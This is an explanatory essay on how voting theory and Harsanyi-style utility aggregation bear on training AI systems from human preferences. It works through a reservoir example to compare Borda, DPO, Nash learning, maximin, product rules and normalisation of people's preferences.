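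In the reservoir example, the three versions of Keep could each get a ninth of the weight, and Moderate and Spend could get a third each. If an option compared with itself counts as a tie, Moderate then wins 58% of the weighted comparisons and Keep wins 56%. The result is close because everyone still prefers the original wording of Keep. If residents' preferences were evenly split among the versions, the reweighting would restore the original scores exactly.

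Procaccia and colleagues proved that their method is robust if people's preferences change only gradually from one reply to a similar one. The guarantee also depends on the measure of similarity. A poor measure would rate "release the water" and "do not release the water" as near-copies because they share most of their words. The developer must also decide which space of possible replies to divide up. The proof assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair of replies, but in practice each reply may appear in only one comparison.

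### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one option to another, Borda never ranks the preferred option lower. But the proof that training follows Borda assumes that each reply's score can be set independently of the others, and a real reward model can't work that way. It has to score replies that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text.

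This limits which rankings are possible. Suppose a reward model's only feature is the amount of water released, with 0 for Keep, 1 for Moderate and 2 for Spend, and the reward is a fixed multiple of that amount. The model can rank the policies from Keep to Spend or from Spend to Keep, but it cannot put Moderate first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with the same structure.

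*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proves that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can give one reply a lower reward than another even though every annotator prefers the first. This can happen even when each annotator's ranking, taken alone, could be fitted perfectly by a linear reward. Such training can also contradict majority preferences that form a consistent ranking.

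Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found a small example that shows the cause. Here is a version with numbers. Three replies have two features each, and all the annotators agree, giving the features weights of 0.5 and 1. The reward model must choose weights whose squares add up to 1. The weights with the smallest loss are about 0.998 and 0.055:

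| Reply | Features | Annotators' score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Everyone prefers C to B, but C gets the lower reward. A differs greatly from B and C on the first feature, so a large weight on that feature reduces the loss on two of the three comparisons. B and C are so similar that ranking them correctly would reduce the loss only slightly.

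Without the limit on the weights, training could multiply the annotators' own weights by a large number and get every comparison right. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement creates a similar limit in practice. When annotators are divided over a pair, large weights produce a score that strongly favors one option, and each annotator who chose the other adds to the loss.

More flexible reward models can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their theorems show that such failures are possible but don't establish how often they occur in a large language model that learns its features during training. Unanimous preferences are also rare when there are many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a handful of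 written principles, as in Constitutional AI, because one reply could then get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

Researchers have proposed three kinds of repair. One, from Hollender and Kraiczy, is to change the data. They proved that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared replies are equally large and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Even then, the rewards can contradict consistent majorities.

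Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top by trying replies in order of their Copeland scores. It places a reply next only if some linear reward can rank it there without reversing a unanimous preference.

Nasipuri and colleagues give each reply its own bonus or deduction on top of the linear reward, and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as possible. If the reward in the water example is minus the amount released, Moderate needs a bonus of just over 1 to come first. The size of the adjustments measures how poorly the features fit people's preferences. A bonus for Moderate doesn't help score a new policy, so a second version of the method also reduces the errors that the linear part makes on its own. On a real dataset about deliberation, this linear part still violated the two conditions,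 but 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Any method that gives each reply one score ranks the replies, so it can't represent majority preferences that form a circle. With the circular ballots, most residents prefer some other policy to whichever one the method ranks first.

Nash learning from human feedback uses pairwise preferences directly. The developer fits a model that takes two replies and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Training is then a game between two versions of the language model. Each produces a reply, and its payoff is the predicted share of people who prefer that reply to its opponent's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no opponent can beat on average.

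Without a penalty for drift, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. With the circular ballots, the trained AI would therefore recommend each policy about a third of the time. With the original ballots, it would always recommend Moderate, even after someone adds two rewordings of Keep, because Moderate beats each of them 70 to 30. Nash learning isn't always this robust. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies have no effect on a maximal lottery, but that near-copies can change it however close they are to the original.

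How much Nash learning adds depends partly on how common circles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a circle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That result must depend on assumptions about where preferences come from, because adding people doesn't by itself create circles. For example, if a thousand communities each cast the same ballots as the original 100 residents, a majority of all the voters would still prefer Moderate to each alternative.

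Finding the equilibrium is harder than fitting a set of scores. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that one algorithm reaches it quickly after an initial phase, provided some equilibrium gives every reply a chance of being chosen. The circular ballots meet that condition, but the original ones don't, because Moderate is chosen every time.

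### Tests with real rankings and real models

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, compared DPO and Nash learning on CoVal, a dataset of rankings that OpenAI collected from people around the world. It contains 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four replies and about 17 people on average. They took the starting probabilities of the replies from the open models Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo. They calculated what ideal training would do, then trained the models to check whether actual training did the same.

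DPO behaved less like Borda than the theorem suggests. Under Borda, an extra voter who ranks a reply first can only help that reply. In one CoVal case, removing a voter raised the probability of that voter's top-ranked reply under DPO from 27% to 87%. A voter's ballot also ranks the other replies, so it can raise a rival's fitted reward by more than the favourite's. The starting model magnified this effect because it assigned the rival almost all the probability before training. When the researchers gave all four replies equal starting probabilities, they found only negligible effects of this kind.

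Nash learning has a different flaw, which is that a reply's probability can fall when someone moves it up their ranking. In one case it dropped from 59% to 45% after one person moved the reply up. Holliday and colleagues proved that this can't happen when everyone ranks all the replies and the drift penalty's strength is at least 0.125. But Munos and colleagues, who introduced Nash learning for language models, reported their results at a strength of 0.008.

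The order of the data also matters in Nash learning, where training on two batches of rankings can produce a different model if the batches are swapped. In an extreme case, one order made the model almost certain to give the second reply, and the other order made it almost certain to give the fourth. At a penalty of 0.01, at least 18% of the CoVal sets showed some effect of order, and the typical effect among those was large. DPO gives the same result in either order, at least in theory. Order effects matter for companies that train models in several stages.

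Effects of a single voter were less common. Depending on the settings, one person could change a reply's probability by at least one percentage point in only 13 to 332 of the 1,399 sets. In about 14% to 20% of those sets, DPO at its default setting lowered a reply's probability when the reply gained a supporter, or raised it when the reply gained an opponent. The corresponding figure for Nash learning reached about 18% with Mistral Nemo. Moving a reply up lowered its probability in about 5% of sets at a penalty of 0.01, and in none at 0.1.

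When Holliday and colleagues trained the models with DPO, the results closely matched the calculations, and nearly all the predicted violations appeared. The match was looser for Nash learning. In some cases the theory predicted that a popular reply with a tiny starting probability would become almost certain, but training favoured another reply that had started out more likely. The theory therefore describes DPO in real models quite well, at least with a few fixed replies, but for Nash learning, researchers also have to check whether training has reached the equilibrium.

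### Choosing the rule on purpose

If the loss function determines the voting rule, a developer could choose the rule first and design the loss to match. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) does this for Copeland's rule and for Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences. For the original residents, Kemeny's rule ranks Moderate first, Keep second and Spend third. This ranking contradicts 120 pairwise preferences, and swapping Keep and Spend would raise that to 130.

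The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. The Kemeny-style loss levels off near 1, so the total is roughly the number of preferences the ranking contradicts. The Copeland-style loss also levels off, so a clear win counts about as much as an overwhelming one. An and colleagues proved that, for any single pair of options, the Copeland-style loss gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. But a reward model has to fit all the pairs at once, and their experiments use only artificial data. An and colleagues make a good case that developers can choose the rule, but not yet that these losses work well in a large language model.

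In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start with how a model's decisions affect each person. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. A model's impact is then a list of numbers, one for each feature, showing how much more or less of that feature the model delivers on average than a coin toss would. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives that person's gain or loss.

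Suppose again that 70 residents care only about garden water and 30 only about stored water, and that the AI faces two equally common kinds of decision. In the first, it can provide 3 more units of garden water by giving up 1 unit of stored water. In the second, it can provide 1 more unit of garden water by giving up 2 units of stored water. If it always favours the gardens, each of the 70 gains 1 unit on average compared with deciding by coin toss, and each of the 30 loses 0.75, for a total gain of 47.5. If it favours the gardens only in the first kind of decision, each of the 70 gains 0.5 and each of the 30 gains 0.25, for a total of 42.5.

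An AI that maximises the total would therefore always favour the gardens. But the designer can add a condition, for example that nobody does worse than under a coin toss. The best policy is then to favour the gardens every time in the first kind of decision and a quarter of the time in the second. The 70 gain 0.625 each, the 30 break even, and the total is 43.75. The condition lowers the total by 3.75 units, and the designer can see who is worse off because of it.

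Wojtowicz and colleagues applied such rules to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. With these rules, unlike with ordinary RLHF, developers can see harm to a minority in the calculation before they deploy the model. But the rules require separate estimates of what each person or group wants, which the usual pooled comparisons don't provide. The totals also depend on a comparison between people, which in the water example is between one resident's garden water and another's stored water.

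## Adding up utilities instead of counting votes

To choose the policy with the largest total benefit, an AI needs a cardinal utility for each resident and each policy, not just each resident's ranking of the policies. The standard way to get these utilities is to ask people which gambles they would accept.

### How gambles turn a ranking into a scale

For one of the 45 residents who rank Spend first, Moderate second and Keep last, we can set the utility of Spend to 1 and the utility of Keep to 0. To find her utility for Moderate, we offer her a choice between Moderate for certain and a lottery that gives Spend with probability *p* and Keep otherwise. She takes the lottery if *p* is close to 1 and refuses it if *p* is close to 0. Her utility for Moderate is the value of *p* in between at which she is indifferent.

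Suppose her utility for Moderate is 0.1, on a scale where Keep is 0 and Spend is 1. She then likes Moderate as much as a gamble with a 10% chance of Spend and a 90% chance of Keep, so Moderate can't be much better for her than Keep. A neighbour with the same ranking but a utility of 0.9 for Moderate would give it up for such a gamble only if the chance of Spend were more than 90%.

The result is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The method works if her preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, take as their starting point. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the usual requirements for a preference ordering, applied to lotteries. The other two are:

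- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of C into both.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then a mixture of A and C is better than B when the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B when the chance of A is small enough.

The utility of a lottery is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a coin toss might decide between Spend and Moderate. She likes Moderate exactly as much as a lottery with a 10% chance of Spend and a 90% chance of Keep, so we can replace Moderate with that lottery. The toss then gives her Spend with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and Keep otherwise, so its utility is 0.55.

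The scores of 0 for Keep and 1 for Spend were arbitrary. As with any cardinal scale, a different zero and unit would change the numbers but not her choices among lotteries.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi used this scale to argue for adding up people's utilities. His theorem concerns a fixed group of people and someone who ranks lotteries on their behalf, here the AI. In its modern form it has three premises:

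- Each person's preferences among lotteries meet the four conditions.
- The AI's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for the group, meets them too.
- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, the AI ranks it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, the AI ranks it strictly higher. This is the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

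We can therefore give each person a positive weight so that the AI ranks every lottery by the weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Harsanyi originally assumed only that the AI is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. This weaker assumption still implies a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short proof for two people who share out fruit, and it works equally well with water. Rosa and Karl can each get a full supply, half a supply or none, and each cares only about their own. Both give a full supply a utility of 1 and none a utility of 0. Half a supply is worth 0.6 to Rosa and 0.9 to Karl. On the AI's scale, a full supply for both scores 1 and nothing for either scores 0. Call the AI's score *w* when Rosa gets a full supply and Karl gets none, and *v* when Karl gets a full supply and Rosa gets none. The score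 for half a supply each follows in four steps:

- Rosa likes half a supply as much as a 60% chance of a full one. If Karl gets nothing either way, the AI must also be indifferent between the two, so half for Rosa and nothing for Karl scores 0.6*w*.
- By the same reasoning, half for Karl and nothing for Rosa scores 0.9*v*.
- Now compare two coin tosses. In a joint toss, both neighbours get half a supply on heads and nothing on tails. In a split toss, only Rosa gets half a supply on heads and only Karl does on tails. Each of them has an even chance of half a supply in either toss, so each is indifferent, and the AI must be too.
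- The joint toss scores half of what "half each" scores. The split toss scores half of 0.6*w* + 0.9*v*. "Half each" therefore scores 0.6*w* + 0.9*v*, a weighted sum of the two neighbours' utilities.

This version assumes that any outcome for Rosa can occur together with any outcome for Karl. The theorem also holds without that assumption, but the weights may then not be unique.

The theorem doesn't determine *w* and *v*. Applying the same argument to a full supply for both people shows only that *w* and *v* add up to 1. If both are 0.5, splitting the water equally scores 0.75 and giving Rosa everything scores 0.5, so the AI splits it. If *w* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.2, splitting it equally scores 0.66 and giving Rosa everything scores 0.8, so Karl gets nothing. Both versions of the AI satisfy every premise of the theorem.

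Because choices can't reveal the right weights, *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) proposes adding up the choices themselves. The planner picks each option with a probability equal to the weighted share of people who would choose it. With equal weights, the reservoir AI would pick Spend 45% of the time, Keep 30% and Moderate 25%, the same probabilities as under random dictatorship.

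Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's because a sum of utilities violates Arrow's independence condition. Comparing Keep with Moderate by this sum requires the size of the gap in utility between them, which for the 45 depends on how much they would risk for a chance of Spend.

Some critics still distrust the result. The essay *Harsanyi's trick* argues that its premises look harmless individually but together assume that value is additive. Suppose you value a holiday only for its length and its distance from home, and you define the length of a lottery between two holidays as their average length. If you also value lotteries only for their length and distance, a coin toss between no trip and a month away must be as good as half a month at the same average distance. This assumes, without anyone intending it, that the first week is worth no more to you than the fourth.

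The comparison weakens Harsanyi's argument less than it seems to. Nothing about holidays justifies treating a 50% chance of a month off as equal to half a month off, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are constructed so that a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. But the essay is right that the premises imply more together than they seem to separately. In particular, the Pareto premise prevents the AI from giving weight to anything about a gamble except how each person regards it.

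### Sum, maximin and product

For the reservoir, set each resident's favourite policy at 1 and least favourite at 0. Suppose questions about gambles give these utilities:

| Residents | Spend | Moderate | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The rankings are those of the original ballots. Three ways of combining the numbers give these results:

| Rule | Spend | Moderate | Keep | Winner |
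|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 45 | 32.5 | 52.5 | Keep |
| Maximin (lowest utility) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Moderate |
| Product of utilities | 0 | 10^−75 | 0 | Moderate |

Keep has the highest total utility and Moderate, the Condorcet winner, has the lowest, although 70 of the 100 residents prefer Moderate to Keep. Those 70 would gain 0.1 each from a switch to Moderate, or 7 in all, while the other 30 would lose 0.9 each, or 27 in all.

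The totals depend heavily on information that the ballots don't contain. If the 75 residents who now give Moderate 0.1 gave it anything above about 0.37, Moderate would have the highest total, even though no one's ranking would have changed. The totals also depend on the decision to scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1. If each unit of utility for the 45 residents counted 1.2 times as much as anyone else's, Spend would win with 54.

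Harsanyi published another argument for the sum in 1953. In it, you choose a policy without knowing which resident you are, with an equal chance of being any of them and having their tastes. Your expected utility is 0.525 under Keep, 0.45 under Spend and 0.325 under Moderate, so Keep is the best choice. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but held that people in that position would choose by maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Here that option is Moderate, because nobody gets less than 0.1.

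Maximin protects people who would be sacrificed to maximize the sum, but it ignores how many people gain and by how much. If Keep gave 99 residents a utility of 1 and one resident 0, and Moderate gave everyone 0.1, maximin would still choose Moderate. Maximin also requires us to compare how well off different people are, which utilities scaled from 0 to 1 don't show. Suppose the 45 residents have private wells and are better off under any policy than everyone else. The worst-off person is then always among the other 55, who get at least 0.9 from Keep, so maximin chooses Keep.

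The product rule comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. It favours balanced outcomes, because a very low utility for one person lowers the product sharply. Doubling one resident's utilities doubles all three products, so the rule doesn't require a common unit. But the result depends heavily on where zero is set. Nash set it at what each side gets if negotiations fail, while the table sets it at each resident's least favourite policy, so a single resident can veto a policy by ranking it last. Moderate would win even if it were worth only 0.001 to the 75.

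Suppose we instead set zero at a burst dam, and everyone's least favourite policy then scores 0.5 and their favourite 1. Moderate is now worth 0.55 to the 75, and Keep is worth 0.95 to the 25. Keep has the largest product, followed by Spend and then Moderate, the same order as under the sum.

A designer who prefers maximin or the product has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the AI can repair only one pipe, Rosa's or Karl's, and a repair is worth 1 to the pipe's owner and 0 to the neighbour. If the AI applies maximin to people's expected utilities, tossing a coin to choose the pipe scores 0.5 and a repair for either neighbour scores 0. The AI then prefers the toss to both of its possible results, which breaks independence. If it instead applies maximin to each result and averages the scores, the toss scores 0. The AI would then rather give each neighbour something worth 0.1 for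 certain, which breaks the Pareto premise because both neighbours prefer the toss. The product rule breaks the same premise in each case.

### The fairness of tossing a coin

Breaking independence may not be a mistake. If Rosa and Karl need the repair equally, an AI that adds up utilities with equal weights rates helping Rosa and helping Karl equally. Independence then implies that tossing a coin between them is just as good as simply repairing Rosa's pipe. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) objected that the toss seems better because it gives both people a fair chance. On this view, independence is a sensible condition for one person's choices but not for a society's. Sen later developed this criticism, as Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

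In the title of his 1975 reply, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought they did not, and that people deciding for others should meet higher standards of rationality than people deciding only for themselves.

An AI that breaks independence also has trouble carrying out its plan. Once the coin has come up for Rosa, the AI again faces a choice between repairing her pipe and tossing a coin, and still prefers to toss. To stop, it has to take the earlier toss into account. But then "Karl lost a fair toss" and "the AI passed Karl over" are different outcomes, and the AI can rank the fair one higher without breaking independence.

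This seems to me the better reply, but it means Harsanyi's framework can include fairness only if people themselves care about it. If neither neighbour minds how the AI decides, an AI that still prefers a fair procedure violates the Pareto premise, because it gives weight to something nobody in the group cares about.

Equality raises a similar problem for the Pareto premise. In the proof, the AI had to be indifferent between the joint toss and the split toss. The neighbours always end up equal in the joint toss, whereas in the split toss one gets water and the other goes without. Someone who values equality for its own sake would prefer the joint toss, even though each person's chances are the same in both. Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that such a person has a principled reason to reject the premise.

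### Do these numbers measure welfare?

Sen's main objection is that, even if all the premises hold, nothing in the theorem shows that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures how well off a person is. Such utilities are useful for predicting what people choose under risk. But a resident may give Moderate a utility of 0.1 because it does little for her, or because she enjoys a gamble.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a simple example in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the total is about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but an AI that maximises the sum of utilities prefers the equal division. Its objective is prioritarian rather than utilitarian, because it gives a benefit more weight when it goes to someone worse off.

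The theorem therefore ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. If it makes sense for you to refuse an even gamble between doubling your well-being and losing it all, then the same curve relating well-being to utility implies that the AI should favour dividing well-being equally between two people. Harsanyi's sum is a sum of well-being only if you should be indifferent to that gamble.

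The difference can change the ranking of the reservoir options. Suppose the residents like risk, so that each utility in the table is the square of the resident's well-being. A utility of 0.1 then corresponds to well-being of about 0.32, and 0.9 to about 0.95. Total well-being is 53.7 under Keep, 48.7 under Moderate and 45 under Spend. Keep still ranks first, but Moderate is now ahead of Spend.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), the economist John Weymark puts Sen's point in mathematical terms. He explains that the criticism rests on the claim that the theory behind these utilities is ordinal, meaning that its conditions concern only which lotteries a person prefers. We use numbers that make a lottery's utility the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities because they are convenient. Their squares or square roots would rank a person's options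 the same way, but the AI's objective would then no longer be a simple sum.

Harsanyi didn't see what a separate measure of welfare would add. He thought that if an AI should choose policies by adding up these utilities, refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen accepted that his own welfare numbers came from introspection and that nobody could infer them from behaviour.

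Greaves largely defends Harsanyi. People can often tell whether one life is going better than another, but before decision theory the word "well-being" had no settled scale for how much better. Asking how much better is a little like asking whether one box is twice the size of another without saying whether you mean height or volume. If this is right, Harsanyi proposed a reasonable way to make the word precise, and his critics are arguing about what the word means.

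In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to meet Sen's demand for an independent measure. They begin with a classical utilitarian who has a welfare number for each person and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. They then suppose that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises.

Moving one unit of welfare from Rosa to Karl leaves the total unchanged, so the utilitarian is indifferent to it. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's ranking must also match a sum of lottery-based utilities, so Rosa must lose exactly as much of that utility as Karl gains. This holds whatever their starting levels of welfare, so a unit of welfare always adds the same amount of utility. The welfare and utility scales therefore differ only in their zero and unit, and anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises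 must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

This removes the gap between utility and welfare only for someone who accepts that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended in that way, and a prioritarian has no reason to accept it. The argument also requires that each person's welfare can vary independently of everyone else's, which is not possible with three policies for a shared reservoir. Even when these conditions are met, the argument does not determine the weights.

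*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) finds a similar match between scales. A theorem much like Harsanyi's exists for utilities that measure the size of an improvement without using lotteries. Hosoya proves that if both theorems apply to the same people, under some technical conditions, the two kinds of utility must coincide for every person. Since a taste for gambling and the size of an improvement seem to have little to do with each other, Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

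Sen's objection matters less for an AI whose purpose is to satisfy preferences, because the utilities describe those preferences correctly whether or not they also measure welfare. But a developer who says that the AI maximises its users' total well-being needs a further argument, because the theorem doesn't show that the utilities measure welfare.

### When people expect different things

Everyone accepted the odds in the gambles so far, but in practice Rosa may expect a wet summer and Karl a dry one. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that when people disagree like this, an AI with fixed weights can fail to choose a plan that everybody prefers.

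In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But if it promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

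No robot with fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27. If Alice's share of the weight is between a third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake. Above two-thirds it gives her the whole cake, and below a third it gives Bob the whole cake. At exactly a third or two-thirds it can either split the cake or give it all to the person with more weight, but at least one of them still expects less than 27.

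A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for someone else, with each person judging by their own expectations. Critch and Russell proved that an AI following such a plan must judge how well an action serves each person using that person's own beliefs, updated on what the AI has observed. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or nine to one, and Alice gets the whole cake. When people share beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

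These shifts add up quickly. Suppose Rosa thinks each month has an 80% chance of being wet, Karl thinks it has a 40% chance, and both treat the months as independent. Each wet month doubles Rosa's weight relative to Karl's. After three wet months she counts eight times as much as he does, and after ten she counts 1,024 times as much. Karl has lost his influence because he was wrong about the weather, even though his need for water hasn't changed.

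Both neighbours would have agreed to this beforehand, since each expected to win. Critch and Russell hope such terms could persuade rival companies or nations to share one AI system instead of racing to build their own. They add that the arrangement works only if the losing side keeps to it after its bets go wrong. They also assume each side knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind.

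But the agreement depends on a mistake. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because they disagree about the odds, and they can't both be right. Greaves reports a related argument from Mongin and the economist Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people have authority over their tastes but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

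That seems right for a public reservoir. An AI with a good forecast should share it with the residents before it treats their disagreement as a reason to bet with their water. But a bet may be the best deal available between two governments that won't accept each other's forecasts.

### Following unanimous preferences only approximately

Designers may have other reasons to depart a little from the Pareto premise. Suppose every resident is indifferent between releasing water by day and by night, but the AI slightly favours night because it is better for the fish. Harsanyi's theorem, read strictly, doesn't apply to this AI.

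Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if an AI overrides unanimous preferences only slightly, its utilities are close to a weighted sum of people's utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone likes option A at least as much as option B, the AI's utility for A is at most ε below its utility for B. Then some weighted sum of people's utilities, with no negative weights and possibly a constant added, is within ε/2 of the AI's utility for every option. On a scale from 0 to 100, an AI that never overrides a unanimous preference by more than 4 points is always within 2 points of such a sum. The converse also holds, so an AI that stays within 2 points of such a sum never overrides a unanimous preference by more than 4.

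The result rules out no ranking if ε is as large as the AI's whole scale. It also relaxes only the Pareto premise. The residents and the AI must still meet the four conditions on lotteries exactly, so the result doesn't cover an AI that violates independence, even slightly, to give Karl a fair chance.

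## How strongly people care, and how to compare it

When every vote counts equally, a mild preference gets as much weight as a desperate one. Suppose 51 residents prefer plan A to plan B by 0.01 units of utility each, and the other 49 prefer B by 1 unit each. A wins the vote, although B would give the 49 residents 49 more units in total and the 51 only 0.51 fewer. If the strengths were reversed, so that the 51 preferred A by 1 unit each and the 49 preferred B by 0.01, A would have a much higher total utility. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only ballots can pick the option with the higher total both times.

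Strength of preference could also settle some majority cycles. In an example from Baum, two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. But the two who prefer B to C do so only slightly, while the third strongly prefers C, so C might be the best choice. Baum finds a hint of this idea in Yudkowsky's remark that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. To use this approach, the designer must measure how strongly each person feels and compare the results between people.

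### Comparing one person's gain with another's

When each resident's preferences are scored from 0 to 1, Keep beats Spend in the reservoir community by 52.5 to 45. If we double the scores of the 45 residents who favour Spend, Spend wins by 90 to 52.5. Those residents would make the same choices under either set of scores, so the AI can't tell from their choices which set to use.

The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in the nineteenth century that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another. But if it were more sensitive in every direction by the same ratio, he added, nobody could ever discover the difference (quoted in Levy and Peart, 2016).

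Lionel Robbins (1932) used this problem against a popular argument for redistribution, which held that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound means less to you the more you have. Robbins accepted that a single person values each extra unit of a good less, but he denied that anyone could extend this scientifically to a comparison between two people. If two economists disagree about whether someone prefers bread to beer, they can ask him or watch what he does. If they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than someone else gets from £2,000, neither method helps. Testing the two men's blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one, a claim we might find hateful but could not prove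 false.

Robbins thought such comparisons were value judgments, which a society could still adopt on ethical grounds or for convenience. Western democracies, for instance, assume for purposes of taxation that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment from 1938, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender". Mises Wire also points out that the comment doesn't dismiss these comparisons as meaningless. An AI's designer could therefore accept Robbins's view and still compare people's preferences, but would have to find a method elsewhere.

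One reply to such doubts is that people compare minds successfully all the time. Before Robbins wrote, the economist Irving Fisher made this argument in *Economic essays*, a 1927 volume in honour of John Bates Clark. He wrote that a housewife knows the wants of her husband and children almost as well as her own, and can assume that the woman beside her has comparable wants. Harsanyi added in 1955 that if two people behave alike in every observable way, we have no good reason to suppose a hidden difference in how much they feel. This answers Jevons's thousandfold difference well, but it is less useful for people who behave differently, such as the residents who disagree about the reservoir.

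Amartya Sen replied that a rough comparison is often enough. We can judge that Nero gained less from burning Rome than the other Romans lost without knowing exactly how to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. In the reservoir community, Keep has a higher total than Moderate unless the 30 residents who favour Keep count for only about a quarter as much as everyone else, so even a very crude comparison could rule out Moderate. But Spend overtakes Keep if the 45 residents who favour Spend count for just 17% more than the others, and it is hard to see how anyone could compare people that precisely.

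Economists often use money as the common unit. They measure how much a person gains from a policy change by the amount that could then be taken from that person to leave them exactly as well off as before. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite research showing that the average of these amounts favours people with high incomes, who will pay more for the same benefit. They argue for also looking at the median, which doesn't require comparing strength of preference between people, though it violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. The median also brings back the original problem, because it is positive whenever more than half of the people gain, so 51 people who gain almost nothing can still outweigh 49 who lose a great deal.

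### Range and variance normalisation

If no fact determines how to compare the strength of different people's preferences, a designer can still choose a scale for the sake of fairness. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) look for a scale that gives everyone an "equal say". Most of their examples concern a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they intend the methods for comparisons between people too.

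The scale used so far is range normalisation, which scores each person's worst option 0 and their best 1. Giving everyone equal weight on this scale means that the gap between your best and worst options counts the same as the gap between mine.

Sen objected that other scales look just as fair. One sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes their scores add up to 1. The 45 then score Spend at 0.91 and Moderate at 0.09, while the 25 who favour Moderate score it at 0.53 and Keep at 0.47. Spend wins with a total of 40.9 to Keep's 39.1. MacAskill and colleagues reject this scale because it treats mirror-image preferences differently, giving more weight to people who find one option outstanding and the rest poor, like the 45, than to people who find one option terrible and the rest good, like the 25.

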